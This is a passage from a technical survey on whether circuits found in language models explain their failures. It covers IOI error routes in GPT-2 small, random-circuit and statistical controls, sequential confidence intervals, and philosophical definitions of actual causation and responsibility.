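The first route starts from the object being given. In the prompt "Then, Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to", the right answer is "Sara". Normally, S-Inhibition Heads use the repetition of "Courtney" to reduce the Name Mover Heads' attention to that name. The added heads bring in information about the object, which alters the signal from the S-Inhibition Heads. The Name Mover Heads then attend more to "Courtney" and copy it.

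To test this route, the researchers took the altered S-Inhibition signal from the enlarged circuit and patched it into the queries of the Name Mover Heads in the original circuit. The original circuit then gave the model's wrong answer on 120 of the 137 prompts. Its heads can therefore produce most of these errors when they receive the altered signal.

In a second test, the researchers replaced the information that the added heads read from the object with what they read from the same sentence when the object is a snack. This restored the right name on 107 of the 137 prompts. When they repeated the test but left the S-Inhibition signal unchanged, 68 of those corrections disappeared, so the object's influence passes through the S-Inhibition Heads in at least those cases. This fits the hypothesis that uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso proposed for the circuit's poor results on sentences with romantic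 objects, but it doesn't show which property of the object matters.

In the second route, five heads in the first layer and later MLP layers change the keys that other heads use to find the right name in the sentence. The Name Mover Heads then attend to it less, while the Negative Name Mover Heads, which lower its logit, attend to it more. Patching only these keys into the original circuit reproduced 35 of the 137 errors, and patching the keys at any other position reproduced none.

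Since 120 and 35 add up to more than 137, either route alone is enough for at least 18 of the errors, so the two counts can't be read as each route's share of the failures. The traces also cover only errors that the enlarged circuit newly matches. The enlarged circuit still gives the right name on 56 of the 225 prompts where the model fails, and the cause of the model's errors on those prompts remains unknown.

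Zhang and colleagues studied one circuit for one task in detail, and they don't claim that the same routes explain errors elsewhere or that their repair would work on other circuits. They consider error agreement a necessary but not sufficient test of whether a circuit explains a model's behaviour. The study is a preprint, its largest model has 8 billion parameters, and each task has a short list of one-token answers. It would be much harder to decide what counts as the same error in a long piece of writing or a sequence of actions.

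### When the mechanism behind the successes predicts the failures

A circuit found on correct answers can help explain errors if the model fails because it uses the same mechanism in the wrong situation. Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) describe a case like this in *The Validation Gap*. They asked four models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters whether solutions to simple addition problems were valid. Each solution stated the sum and then a conclusion, such as "5 + 8 = 13. Thus, Jane has 13 apples."

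When only one of the two numbers was wrong, the models' average accuracy ranged from 59% to 99%. The researchers kept the prompts that the models judged correctly and found circuits of 100 to 900 connections with faithfulness close to 100%. These circuits contained what they call consistency heads, which respond when the digits of the sum match those of the conclusion.

If a model mainly checks whether the result of the equation matches the final answer, it should miss a mistake that appears in both places, as in "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 16 apples." The four models did badly on such problems, with accuracies of 3%, 12%, 12% and 41%. This is stronger evidence for this explanation than a good faithfulness score, because the explanation predicted failures on a kind of prompt that the researchers had not used to find the circuits.

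In one of two interventions that support the account, the researchers copied the attention patterns of a few consistency heads from a prompt with a mismatch into a prompt with the same mistake in both places. The models then detected the mistake much more often. But the researchers multiplied the copied patterns by 3.1 to 3.4, so the result shows what a strong signal from these heads can do, not how much their ordinary signal contributes.

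The second intervention addressed why the models missed the mistake even though all four could calculate the sums perfectly. In Qwen 2.5 1.5B, the correct sum becomes readable only in the higher layers, after the consistency check in the middle layers. Adding the activation from layer 22 to layer 1 raised the model's accuracy on repeated mistakes by about 81 points.

Bertolazzi and colleagues measured faithfulness on prompts that the models judge correctly, so their scores don't measure how often the circuits alone would give the same wrong verdicts. They also warn that their search method, a gradient-based approximation, doesn't guarantee complete circuits. Measuring error agreement on the repeated mistakes would show whether the circuit, including the consistency heads, is enough to produce them.

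### Weak support and competing mechanisms

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, looked for the cause of wrong answers to arithmetic problems such as "226 − 68 =". Using only prompts that Llama 3 8B answers correctly, they found a circuit with an average faithfulness of 0.96. Some of its neurons each follow a simple rule. One, for example, supports every answer between 150 and 180 when the result of a subtraction falls in that range. Together, many such rules usually give the right answer the most support.

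They proposed that the model might still fail either because too few of these neurons apply to the prompt or because the neurons that do apply give the right answer too little support. They compared 50 prompts the model got right with 50 it got wrong. The failing prompts had more applicable neurons on average, which counts against the first reason. The neurons' total contribution to the right answer's logit was slightly lower on the failing prompts, which fits the second.

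That difference is small and is an average over 50 prompts. It can explain why the model didn't give the right answer but not why it gave a particular wrong one, because the comparison covers only the neurons' support for the right answer. Explaining a specific error would also require measuring their support for the answer the model gave.

*Failure by Interference* (2025) studies language models that make mistakes when closing brackets, and sorts attention heads and neurons by whether they reliably favour the correct token over other tokens. On this account, a mistake happens when unreliable components outweigh reliable ones. A model can therefore contain a sound mechanism, which a search on correct answers would find, and still give a wrong answer. The analysis covers only components that contribute directly to the output at the last token, so it would miss causes further upstream, such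 as the first-layer heads that change which name GPT-2 small retrieves.

### Finding circuits from the failures themselves

Researchers can start from a recurring mistake, rather than from correct answers, and look for the parts of the network that cause it. *RESCUE* (2026) does this for grade-school maths problems. It groups a model's failures by type of error and, for each group, searches for a small circuit whose removal corrects the errors.

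In Qwen3-8B, ablating these circuits raised accuracy on the corresponding failures from 0–4% to 76–94%. Each circuit contained less than 0.5% of the candidate units, and ablating it changed the model's score on a broader evaluation by at most 0.75 points. Ablating an equally small set of arbitrarily chosen units did not produce the same improvement, which is evidence that the circuits contribute to the failures.

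This is evidence that the circuits are necessary for the errors, but not that they are sufficient. Running them alone on the failing prompts and measuring error agreement would test sufficiency. The search selects circuits for their ability to repair a group of failures, so a fair estimate of the repair rate requires examples that were not used in the search.

### Locating failures in an agent's memory

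When a system calls a model several times, an investigator may first need to know which call went wrong. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied a language-model assistant that stores facts between conversations. The assistant extracts facts from a conversation (the Write stage), decides whether to add, change or delete stored facts (Manage), and answers a question from what it has stored (Read). An error in any stage can lead to the same fluent wrong answer.

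The researchers traced circuits of learned features for each stage in several versions of Qwen-3, using only cases that the model handled correctly. They then built a diagnostic from these circuits. For each wrong answer, it repeats the Read stage three times, each time removing 30 features associated with one of the three stages. It attributes the error to the stage for which the removal most reduces the probability of the model's answer.

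On 193 failures by the 8-billion-parameter version, the diagnostic identified the right stage in 76.2% of cases. A language model given the full record of each case scored 73.1%, and a classifier trained on the model's activations scored 67.4%. The diagnostic's accuracy was 57.1% for the 4-billion-parameter version and 70.4% for the 14-billion-parameter version. On two other memory benchmarks, the diagnostic for the 8-billion-parameter version scored 68.3% and 72.5% without changes.

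The lead over the language-model judge amounts to six failures out of 193. The reference labels are also imperfect, because some of them came from a language model that agreed with human annotators 84% of the time on a sample. The reported baseline of 51.0% for always guessing the most common stage looks wrong too, because that stage accounts for only 79 of the 193 failures, or 41%.

The 76.2% is how often Mao and colleagues' diagnostic identifies the right stage, which is different from error agreement. They didn't test whether the circuits produce the wrong answers when run alone. The diagnostic examines only the final Read stage, so it identifies a Write or Manage failure from traces in a later run. Strengthening the features for the Write and Read stages did little to prevent failures. Only the 8-billion-parameter version improved consistently, recalling 92% to 93% of the facts instead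 of 90%.

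## Random circuits, rival circuits and sampling error

Reproducing 80% of a model's failures would be weak evidence that a circuit explains them well if an arbitrary circuit of the same size reproduced 70%, if a very different circuit also reproduced 80%, or if the investigator had only five failures to test.

### Random circuits of the same size

Researchers can judge a circuit's score by comparing it with the scores of random circuits of the same size, measured in the same way. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports this control for 75 circuits that ACDC found in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The task was to continue a repeated sequence. After "A B C D" and some unrelated words, the model reads "A B C" again and should predict "D". Every circuit did better than all 100 random sets of connections drawn for it.

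A circuit no better than a random set would come first out of 101 only about 1% of the time, so luck is an unlikely explanation for the result. But these random sets were easy to beat. They didn't have to form paths from the prompt to the answer, so some of their connections probably weren't part of one. The comparison also favours the circuit because ACDC tested each connection before keeping it, while nobody selected the random sets for their performance.

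Researchers can make the control harder to beat. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) built random circuits only from paths that run all the way from the prompt to the output. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) drew the same numbers of attention heads and MLP layers from outside the circuit as it has inside, since removing an MLP layer can do far more damage than removing a head.

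Researchers investigating a failure should also score the random circuits on the failing prompts, because even random additions to the IOI circuit roughly doubled its error agreement in the test by Zhang and colleagues.

### Tests for equivalence, independence and minimality

Shi and colleagues designed three statistical tests for circuits. Unlike Wang and colleagues' completeness and minimality tests, these don't require a search through subsets of the circuit.

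The equivalence test compares the circuit with the full model on each prompt, using a score such as the logit difference. If the two are equivalent, each should score higher on about half of the prompts. The circuit fails if the share of prompts on which it scores higher is significantly outside 40% to 60%.

The independence test checks whether the circuit contains everything the model uses for the task. The researchers remove the circuit, score the rest of the model on every prompt, and measure the statistical relationship between these scores and the full model's. They then shuffle the full model's scores among the prompts many times. If the relationship is rarely as strong after shuffling, the rest of the model still carries information about the task, and the circuit fails the test.

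The minimality test checks whether each connection in a circuit matters more than an arbitrary one. The test adds a random path to the circuit, removes one connection from that path, and records how much the circuit's performance changes. It repeats this 1,000 or 10,000 times to estimate how much change to expect from connections that don't matter. Removing one of the circuit's own connections should change performance more than removing at least 90% of these random ones does. The circuit fails if even one of its connections clearly falls short.

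| Circuit | Share of prompts on which it beats the model | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two circuits in Tracr models | Identical scores | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction, two-layer model | 3% | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| IOI, GPT-2 small | 24% | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than, GPT-2 small | 7% | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Docstring, four-layer model | 10% | Fail | Fail | Unclear |

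The Tracr circuits come from written programs, so their success shows that correct circuits can pass. None of the four circuits found in trained models passed all three tests. The docstring circuit's minimality result is unclear because the main text reports a pass while the appendix reports a failure, with fewer than half of the connections standing out from the random ones.

The equivalence test depends only on whether the circuit or the full model scores higher on each prompt, so a circuit that falls short by 0.001 on every prompt would fail, while one that misses by 5 in either direction equally often would pass. The equivalence and independence tests both take a good circuit as the null hypothesis, so a circuit can pass because there were too few prompts. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often this happens. The minimality test removes one connection at a time, so it counts connections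 as unnecessary if they can replace each other.

Failing these tests doesn't make a circuit arbitrary. Shi and colleagues found that the IOI and greater-than circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections. If the circuit hypothesis is right, a random circuit should be as faithful as the real one only when it happens to contain all of it. But they could also remove about half of the greater-than circuit's connections and a fifth of the IOI circuit's with little effect on faithfulness.

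Comparisons based on removal were less reliable. When the researchers replaced activations with ones from corrupted prompts, ablating the whole model did less damage than ablating only the IOI circuit or only the greater-than circuit. This pattern disappeared under zero ablation. They conclude that the damage from removing a circuit isn't enough to judge its quality.

### Explanations of untrained networks

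In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis didn't correct for the number of brain regions tested, so it found some that seemed to respond. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has a similar problem, because researchers have obtained plausible explanations from networks with random weights. The affected methods include probes, learned features, circuit discovery and the flexible alignment maps that reached 100% IIA on untrained models.

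The proposed remedy is to run the same method on untrained copies of the network and compare the scores. If the researchers use B copies, the probability of getting such a high score by chance is estimated as

p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

With 20 copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. With 100 copies, it is 0.0099.

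The paper compares probes on BERT with probes on 100 randomized copies. Probes for the sentiment of film reviews did much better than guessing at every layer, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the randomized copies. For parts of speech, such as noun or verb, only the middle layers clearly did better than the copies. The words themselves carry much of this information, and some of it survives a pass through random layers. Comparing a probe only with guessing therefore credits the trained network with information that was already in its input.

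These experiments don't show how often a circuit search returns a high score when there is no mechanism to find, but researchers could run the same comparison on circuits by searching for one in each untrained copy and recording the best score. Random circuits drawn from the trained model can't replace this control, because they only show whether the selected connections are better than others in the same model.

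### Different circuits with the same score

A circuit can beat every random control even when other circuits are just as good. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* demonstrates this with an OR mechanism whose parts, A and B, each copy the input. A alone, B alone and both together are perfectly faithful circuits. Preferring the smallest circuit rules out the one with both parts but gives no reason to choose A over B.

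Swaps can settle the question in this case. If researchers set A to 1 when the input is 0, the model's output becomes 1. The circuit made of B alone doesn't contain A, so it predicts 0. Only the circuit with both parts predicts the result of every such swap. But in a large network, researchers don't know in advance which swaps will separate the rival circuits.

Rival circuits are common in small networks. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Maxime Méloux and colleagues trained tiny networks on logical functions in 2025 and checked every candidate explanation. They found several error-free circuits for the same network, several interpretations of the same circuit, and several algorithms that matched the same network. The number of valid explanations grew sharply with network size.

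The 75 Pythia circuits show the same thing in language models. The researchers drew the words for the copying task from four ranges of word frequency and from a mixture of them, then ran ACDC three times on each with new words. In the largest model, two circuits from the same range shared on average 38.5% of the connections found in either one, and two from different ranges shared 36.6%. In the smallest model, the figures were 79.5% and 76.3%.

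Despite these differences, the researchers argue that the circuits implement one mechanism:

- Connections found for only one range also helped on the other ranges, with 81% to 97% of the benefit they gave on their own.
- In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most ranges recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.
- Swapping internal activations between ranges indicated that the model represents rare and common words interchangeably on this task.

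They also checked that their tests could detect two mechanisms when two exist. They trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and answer from memory after another, and the tests distinguished the two mechanisms.

On this account, ACDC picks one of many equally good sets of connections, and small differences in the prompts determine which. The researchers advise running the search several times and keeping the connections that most runs select, which raised accuracy by about five points. They also advise testing exactly the selected connections, because letting every component in a circuit keep all its outgoing connections raised accuracy by up to 85 points, which hid the differences between circuits.

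The argument for one mechanism is convincing for this task, but copying is a narrow task, and the four larger models got it right at least 92.9% of the time. The researchers scored the circuits by how often they gave the correct answer, so circuits that are interchangeable on successes may still differ on failures. For example, the manual and EAP-IG circuits for IOI matched almost all of the model's correct answers but very different shares of its errors. Prompts that the model fails can therefore distinguish rival circuits that look equal on the task as a whole.

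### Whether the circuit is specific to the task

Circuits for the same task differ even more when they come from different methods. Li and Subramani used EAP-IG and RelP to find circuits for six tasks in five models. The two methods' circuits for the same task shared 23% of their components, while EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks shared 56%. A circuit's components can therefore depend more on the method than on the task.

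Li and Subramani then tested whether each circuit was specific to its task. They set the circuit's components to zero and measured the drop in accuracy on that task, then zeroed each of the other five tasks' circuits and measured the drop on the same task. The specificity gap is the drop from the task's own circuit minus the average drop from the others. If zeroing the addition circuit lowers accuracy on addition by 40 points, and zeroing the other circuits lowers it by 35 points on average, the gap is 5 points.

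For circuits of heads and MLP layers, ablating a task's own circuit did only slightly more harm than ablating another task's circuit, with a gap of 0.7 points for EAP-IG and 5.4 points for RelP. Most of these circuits had passed the random control, because ablating them did more harm than ablating the same number and types of components from elsewhere. A circuit that passes this control may still consist of parts that the model needs for almost everything. In the two Gemma 2 models, for example, more than 90% of the components in the EAP-IG circuits were MLP layers.

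A small gap could also arise if ablating either circuit brought accuracy close to chance, since ablating the task's own circuit could then do little more damage than ablating the other. Li and Subramani report the same conclusion under mean ablation, which is less disruptive, but this doesn't rule out the problem.

Circuits made of individual neurons were much more specific, but they varied from prompt to prompt. With EAP-IG, the neurons that recurred on at least half of a task's prompts made up a median of 3.9% of the circuit for any one prompt, compared with 88.6% for circuits of heads and MLP layers. A neuron circuit can therefore describe one failure fairly specifically but be of little use for explaining another.

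To check whether a circuit is specific to a failure, an investigator can ablate circuits for unrelated behaviours and count how many of the failures disappear. If ablating these circuits removes as many failures as ablating the proposed one, the drop probably comes from general damage to the model or from parts the circuits share.

### Why a few failures give a wide range

A circuit that passes all these controls may still have an uncertain score, because failures are often scarce. GPT-2 small makes about 9 errors per 1,000 IOI prompts, and a real incident may involve only one or a few failures. Investigators also have to set some of the failures aside for testing.

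Suppose a circuit reproduces 20 of 25 such failures, an error agreement of 80%. Another 25 failures of the same kind would probably give a somewhat different figure. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate in at least about 95% of samples. The Wilson score interval, a standard choice for proportions, contains every rate *p* that satisfies

|0.80 − *p*| ≤ 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/25)

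The square root is the typical sampling error if the true rate is *p*. Solving for *p* gives a range of 61% to 91% for the share of failures the circuit might reproduce.

The calculation assumes that the failures are independent. Twenty-five failures from one sentence template, or from consecutive steps of one incident, may be nearly the same failure repeated, which would make the true uncertainty larger. The interval also does not include uncertainty from the choice of ablation or from rival circuits.

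The same calculation helps judge earlier results. The manual IOI circuit's error agreement of 15.2% under mean ablation comes from 884 errors, which gives an interval of about 13% to 18%, so sampling error can't explain why the EAP-IG circuit reached 41.7%. For the memory diagnostic by Mao and colleagues, the interval is about 70% to 82%, which includes the language-model judge's 73.1%.

### Checking the result while the test is running

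A 95% interval has its stated reliability only if the analyst fixes the number of prompts in advance and calculates the interval once. But analysts often check the results as they come in and stop when the score seems good enough. Each check is another chance to stop on a score that is good by luck, so the real error rate rises above 5%.

Asiaee proposes intervals that stay valid however often the analyst looks. The analyst first declares what to estimate, which must be the average of a score between 0 and 1 over a stated set of prompts and interventions. Error agreement qualifies, because each failing prompt scores either 1 or 0. For a number of prompts *n* fixed in advance, a result called Hoeffding's inequality gives the interval

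observed average ± √(ln(2/δ) / (2*n*))

where δ is the permitted error rate, here 0.05. To allow a look after every prompt, Asiaee divides δ among the looks and gives the *n*th look a share of 6δ/(π²*n*²). Since 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 and so on adds up to π²/6, the shares never total more than δ. The chance that any of the intervals misses the true value is therefore at most 5%, even if the analyst never stops.

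| Failures reproduced | Wilson, one look | Hoeffding, one look | Hoeffding, any number of looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 5 | 38–96% | 19–100% | 0–100% |
| 20 of 25 | 61–91% | 53–100% | 34–100% |
| 80 of 100 | 71–87% | 66–94% | 54–100% |
| 800 of 1,000 | 77–82% | 76–84% | 71–89% |

An analyst who is free to keep looking at the results loses a lot of precision when there are few failures. Asiaee reduces this loss with a second method, based on betting. It tests a candidate rate, such as 50%, with an imaginary gambler who starts with one coin and bets against that rate in a game that would be fair if the rate were correct. If the rate is correct, the chance that the gambler ever reaches 20 coins is at most 5%, so the analyst can reject the rate as soon as the gambler gets there.

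If the bet is always 0.5, each reproduced failure multiplies the gambler's coins by 1 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 1.25, and each miss multiplies them by 1 + 0.5 × (0 − 0.5) = 0.75. After 20 reproduced failures and 5 misses, the gambler has 1.25²⁰ × 0.75⁵ = 20.6 coins, enough to reject 50% and every lower rate. The Hoeffding version could reject only rates below 34%. Asiaee's method adjusts the bet as results come in, and in his experiments betting reduced the number of trials needed to confirm a claim by a factor of 10 to 30.

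Analysts may also want to concentrate on the interventions where an explanation seems to fail. This finds problems faster but biases the average, so Asiaee weights each result. Suppose one kind of swap makes up 1% of the declared tests. If the analyst draws half of the tests from the declared mixture and uses the other half only for this kind of swap, it makes up 50.5% of the tests run. Each of its results then gets a weight of 0.01/0.505, or about 0.02, and every other result gets a weight of 2. The weighted average still estimates the declared target.

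Requiring scores to lie between 0 and 1 is a drawback for normalized ratios. When Asiaee applies the method to activation patching, he clips each prompt's value to this range, which discards the values below 0 or above 1 that can reveal a mismatch between a circuit and the model.

Choosing among many circuits causes a similar problem to looking many times, because the best of 20 circuits may rank first partly by luck. A simple correction is to divide the permitted error rate by the number of tests, as Shi and colleagues do when they test many connections. With 20 circuits, a 5% error rate becomes 0.25% for each. If the best circuit reproduced 20 of 25 failures, its Wilson interval would widen from 61–91% to 50–94%.

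## How much explained behaviour justifies calling a mechanism the cause

A circuit can beat random controls, hold up on new prompts and have a narrow confidence interval, and an investigator still has to decide whether to call it the cause of the failure. One way to decide is to set a cut-off on the score. The argument for a cut-off has three premises:

1. The score measures the share of the target behaviour that the circuit explains.
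2. Above some value, such as 95%, the unexplained part is negligible.
3. A circuit that leaves only a negligible part unexplained is the cause.

Each premise fails in ordinary cases.

### Why a small residual can contain every failure

In Zhang and colleagues' test, GPT-2 small got 884 of 100,000 IOI prompts wrong, so a circuit that always gave the right name would agree with the model on 99.1% of them. That agreement is above any cut-off in common use, but the 0.9% where they disagree contains every failure.

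The same thing happens with any rare failure. If a model fails on a share *e* of the prompts, a circuit that never fails agrees with it on 1 − *e* of them. Such a circuit therefore passes a 95% cut-off whenever the model fails on fewer than one prompt in 20.

Raising the cut-off for overall agreement is impractical. Suppose the model fails on a share *e* of the prompts and the circuit disagrees with the model on a share *d*. In the worst case, every disagreement falls on a failure, so the circuit reproduces only (*e* − *d*)/*e* of the failures. To guarantee that the circuit reproduces 80% of the failures on the IOI task, *d* can be at most 0.177%, so overall agreement must be at least 99.82%. For a failure that occurs once in a million prompts, agreement must be at least 99.99998%.

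Scoring the circuit only on the failures, as error agreement does, avoids this problem because a circuit that never fails scores 0. But the errors a circuit doesn't reproduce can still matter, even if there are few of them. If an assistant sends 884 messages to the wrong person and a circuit reproduces 80% of these errors, about 177 remain, and they could include every message that contained medical records.

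### Why explained shares need not add up to 100%

The scores of separate parts need not add up to 100%, so a part's score can't be read as its share of the behaviour. In an OR mechanism, where either of two parts is enough to produce the behaviour, each part scores 100% alone, and in an AND mechanism, where both are needed, each scores 0% alone.

Most real cases probably lie in between. Let v(A) be the output when only mechanism A is working and v(B) the output when only B is, on a scale where 0 is the output with neither and 1 the output with both. The interaction is whatever the two separate outputs leave unaccounted for:

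interaction = 1 − v(A) − v(B)

Removing A leaves v(B), so the loss is 1 − v(B), which equals v(A) plus the interaction. So the two natural ways to measure A's share, running it alone and removing it, differ by exactly the interaction.

Suppose v(A) is 0.7 and v(B) is 0.6, which makes the interaction −0.3. When each mechanism runs alone, A seems to explain 70% of the behaviour and B 60%, a total of 130%. Judged by removal, A explains 40% and B 30%, a total of 70%. Both sets of figures are correct, but neither divides the behaviour between the mechanisms.

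The Shapley value, a method from game theory, makes the shares add up. In a case like this, it averages the two figures for each mechanism, which gives A 55% and B 45%. But it splits the interaction equally by convention, and no experiment on the network would show A producing 55% of the behaviour. The two routes that Zhang and colleagues traced to the wrong name overlap in the same way in a real model.

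### What it means to cause an event

A circuit that accounts for all of a model's behaviour may not be the only one that does. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) defines a circuit as a part of the model's computation that fully recreates its behaviour on its own, and notes that circuits are not unique even under this strict definition.

The best-known definitions of causation are based on what would have happened if something had been different, not on the share of behaviour explained. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) starts from the "but-for" test used in law, under which A caused B if B would not have happened without A.

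His standard example shows why the but-for test isn't enough. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it, but Billy's would have hit it a moment later. The bottle would have broken without Suzy's throw, so by the but-for test, she didn't cause it to break, which is plainly wrong.

Halpern replaces the test with three conditions. X is an actual cause of an outcome if:

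1. X and the outcome both happened.
2. Changing X prevents the outcome while some set of other variables stays at the values it actually had. The set may be empty, in which case this is the but-for test.
3. No smaller part of X meets the first two conditions.

Billy's rock did not hit the bottle. If we hold that fact fixed and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so her throw is a cause. Billy's throw is not a cause, because the bottle breaks without it, whatever else we hold at its actual value.

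When Wang and colleagues ablated the three Name Mover Heads in GPT-2 small, backup heads took over and the logit difference fell by only 5%, so a but-for test would suggest that the Name Mover Heads hardly matter. Under Halpern's definition, an investigator would ablate them while holding the backup heads at their activations from the intact run. If the model then loses its preference for the right name, the Name Mover Heads were a cause of the answer, even though the backup heads would have taken over without them. *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (2026) adopts Halpern's definition for neural networks partly because it handles this kind of pre-emption.

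The definition also distinguishes the two cases in which shares do not sum to the whole. In another of Halpern's examples, lightning strikes a forest and an arsonist drops a lit match in it. If the forest burns only when both happen, each is a cause of the fire. If either is enough, the two together are the cause, and each is only part of it.

Halpern and Pearl reached a different verdict in *Causes and Explanations*, using an earlier version of the definition. In their example with two arsonists, each match is a cause of the fire whether or not one match alone would have been enough. Beckers (2021) writes in *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* that dozens of papers have tried to improve on Pearl's account, and Halpern says he knows of no way to argue convincingly that any definition is the right one.

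The verdict also depends on which variables the investigator includes. Halpern adds variables to the forest example that record whether the fire came from the lightning alone, the match alone or both. The lightning and the match then each become a cause in their own right, even when either would have been enough. Halpern and Pearl see this dependence as an advantage because it focuses the debate on which model represents the situation better.

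Investigators can read a neural network's equations exactly, but they still have to choose whether to use heads, neurons, learned features or connections as variables. The same failure can have different causes under different choices, so calling a mechanism "the cause" means little unless the investigator also names the test and the variables.

### Degrees of responsibility

Causation in this sense is all or nothing, while investigators usually want to say how much a mechanism mattered. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, define a degree of responsibility:

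responsibility = 1/(*k* + 1)

Here *k* is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on the cause in question. If a candidate wins an election 6–5, each of the six supporters has a responsibility of 1, because any one of them could have changed the result. If the candidate wins 11–0, five others would have to switch before one supporter's vote mattered, so each supporter has a responsibility of 1/6.

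The same calculation works for a wrong answer. Suppose the logit for the wrong answer, "John", is 1.5 higher than the logit for "Mary", and three heads each contribute 1.0 to that margin. Ablating one head leaves a margin of 0.5, so the model still fails, but ablating two corrects the answer. Each head therefore has a responsibility of 1/2, and the three responsibilities add up to 1.5. If the margin were only 0.5, ablating any one head would correct the answer, and each would have a responsibility of 1.

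Responsibility measures how close the outcome was to depending on a component, not how much the component contributed. If the margin is 1.5 and two heads contribute 1.4 and 0.2, correcting the answer requires ablating both. Each head therefore has a responsibility of 1/2, although one contributes seven times as much as the other.

The measure does have a practical use because, as Chockler and Halpern point out, a low value is a sign of fault tolerance. If three components each have a responsibility of 1/3 for keeping a system working, it can survive the loss of any two. The same redundancy makes a failure harder to repair, because when three mechanisms can each produce the wrong answer alone, a repair has to disable all three.

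The degrees also seem to match how people assign responsibility. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a survey of research on how people explain things, reports experiments in which Chockler and Halpern's model predicted people's judgments of group members' responsibility better than a simple counterfactual model did.

A figure of 50% can therefore mean at least three things: a degree of responsibility, the share of failures a circuit reproduces, or a probability, if the investigator thinks two rival circuits are equally likely and only one was at work. Chockler and Halpern treat this uncertainty separately from responsibility, as a degree of blame. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner and only one has live bullets, but none of them knows which. The one with live bullets has a responsibility of 1 for the death and the others 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

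### Interventions, parts and relevant detail

Other philosophers ask what makes something part of an explanation at all. In *Making Things Happen* (2003), James Woodward argues that X causes Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y, or its probability, under some background conditions. The intervention must affect Y only through X.

This standard is easy to meet, because a head counts as a cause if ablating it changes the answer in some circumstances, whether it accounts for 2% of the failures or 90%. Woodward also grades causal relations, for example by their stability, meaning the range of background conditions over which they hold. If ablating a circuit corrects errors on all 15 sentence templates, the causal relation is more stable than if it corrects errors on only one, though both results show a causal relation.

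A circuit also differs from a match that starts a fire, because it is part of the system whose behaviour it is meant to explain. In *Explaining the Brain* (2007), Carl Craver calls the relation between a mechanism's behaviour and its working parts constitutive relevance, and distinguishes it from causation. Under his test, changing the part should change the behaviour of the whole, and making the whole engage in the behaviour should change what the part does.

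Most circuit studies emphasize the first direction. For a failure, testing the other direction means checking whether the component behaves differently when the model fails than when it succeeds. A component that does the same thing in both cases may be necessary for the failure, as oxygen is for a forest fire, but it doesn't explain why the model failed on these prompts and not on others.

Craver and David Kaplan apply a similar idea to the residual in *Are More Details Better?* (2020). They argue that a complete explanation contains all the relevant factors and only those, and that relevance depends on the contrast being explained. This is their reply to critics who claimed that, on the mechanists' view, adding detail always improves an explanation. For example, an explanation of why GPT-2 small answered "John" rather than "Mary" can omit the components that make it produce a name at all,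 but an explanation of why it produced a name rather than some other word must include them.

On this view, what a circuit leaves unexplained matters more than how much it leaves unexplained. The 26-head IOI circuit had a faithfulness of 0.956, but it lacked most of what distinguishes the failing prompts from the others. By Craver and Kaplan's standard, it explains fairly completely why the model usually succeeds, but it explains poorly why the model sometimes fails.

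### One failure or a failure rate

Halpern distinguishes general causal claims, such as "smoking causes lung cancer", from claims about particular events, such as the claim that David's smoking caused his cancer. A score averaged over many prompts supports a general claim, but an incident investigation often concerns a particular event.

Evidence that a circuit caused a particular failure has to come from that failure. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) treats necessity as a claim about a specific input: ablating the component would have changed the model's output on that input. The claim must also specify what stays fixed during the ablation. A circuit that is necessary for 80% of the failures in a test set may have nothing to do with the one under investigation.

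Chance complicates the question, because language models often pick their words at random according to the probabilities they compute. Suppose a model picked a wrong word that it had given a probability of 10%, and ablating a circuit lowers this to 2%. The model might still have picked the word without the circuit. If the ablation never turns a right answer into a wrong one, the probability that the failure would not have happened without the circuit is (0.10 − 0.02)/0.10, or 80%. This figure applies to that one failure and doesn't measure how many failures the circuit explains.

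An investigator explaining a failure rate has to count the failures an ablation creates as well as those it corrects. Suppose ablating a component corrects 600 of the 884 IOI errors but causes 500 new ones. The component was necessary for 68% of the original errors, but ablating it reduces the total by only 11%, to 784. The 11% figure is the relevant one for deciding whether to remove the component.

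A component can also push every answer in the wrong direction yet cause few failures. If a head adds 0.3 to the wrong name's logit on every prompt, it is necessary only for the failures with a margin below 0.3. On a failure with a margin of 2.0, the model would still have been wrong without the head.

Barez and colleagues propose measuring behavioural coverage, the share of prompts on which an intervention has at least some minimum effect. With a minimum of 0.2 logits, this head would have 100% coverage. Counting only the prompts on which the answer changes gives a better idea of how many failures depend on the head.

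### The cut-offs researchers use

Several studies use a cut-off on a score, usually to decide which circuit to analyse.

| Source | Cut-off | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Normalized faithfulness of at least 0.85 | Choosing the smallest EAP-IG and Edge Pruning circuits that qualify |
| *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* | Faithfulness of 85% | Choosing the smallest circuit that qualifies |
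| *GKnow* | Faithfulness of 80% | Choosing the smallest circuit that qualifies |
| Korznikov and colleagues | Faithfulness of at least 0.95 | Deciding when a circuit has enough neurons |

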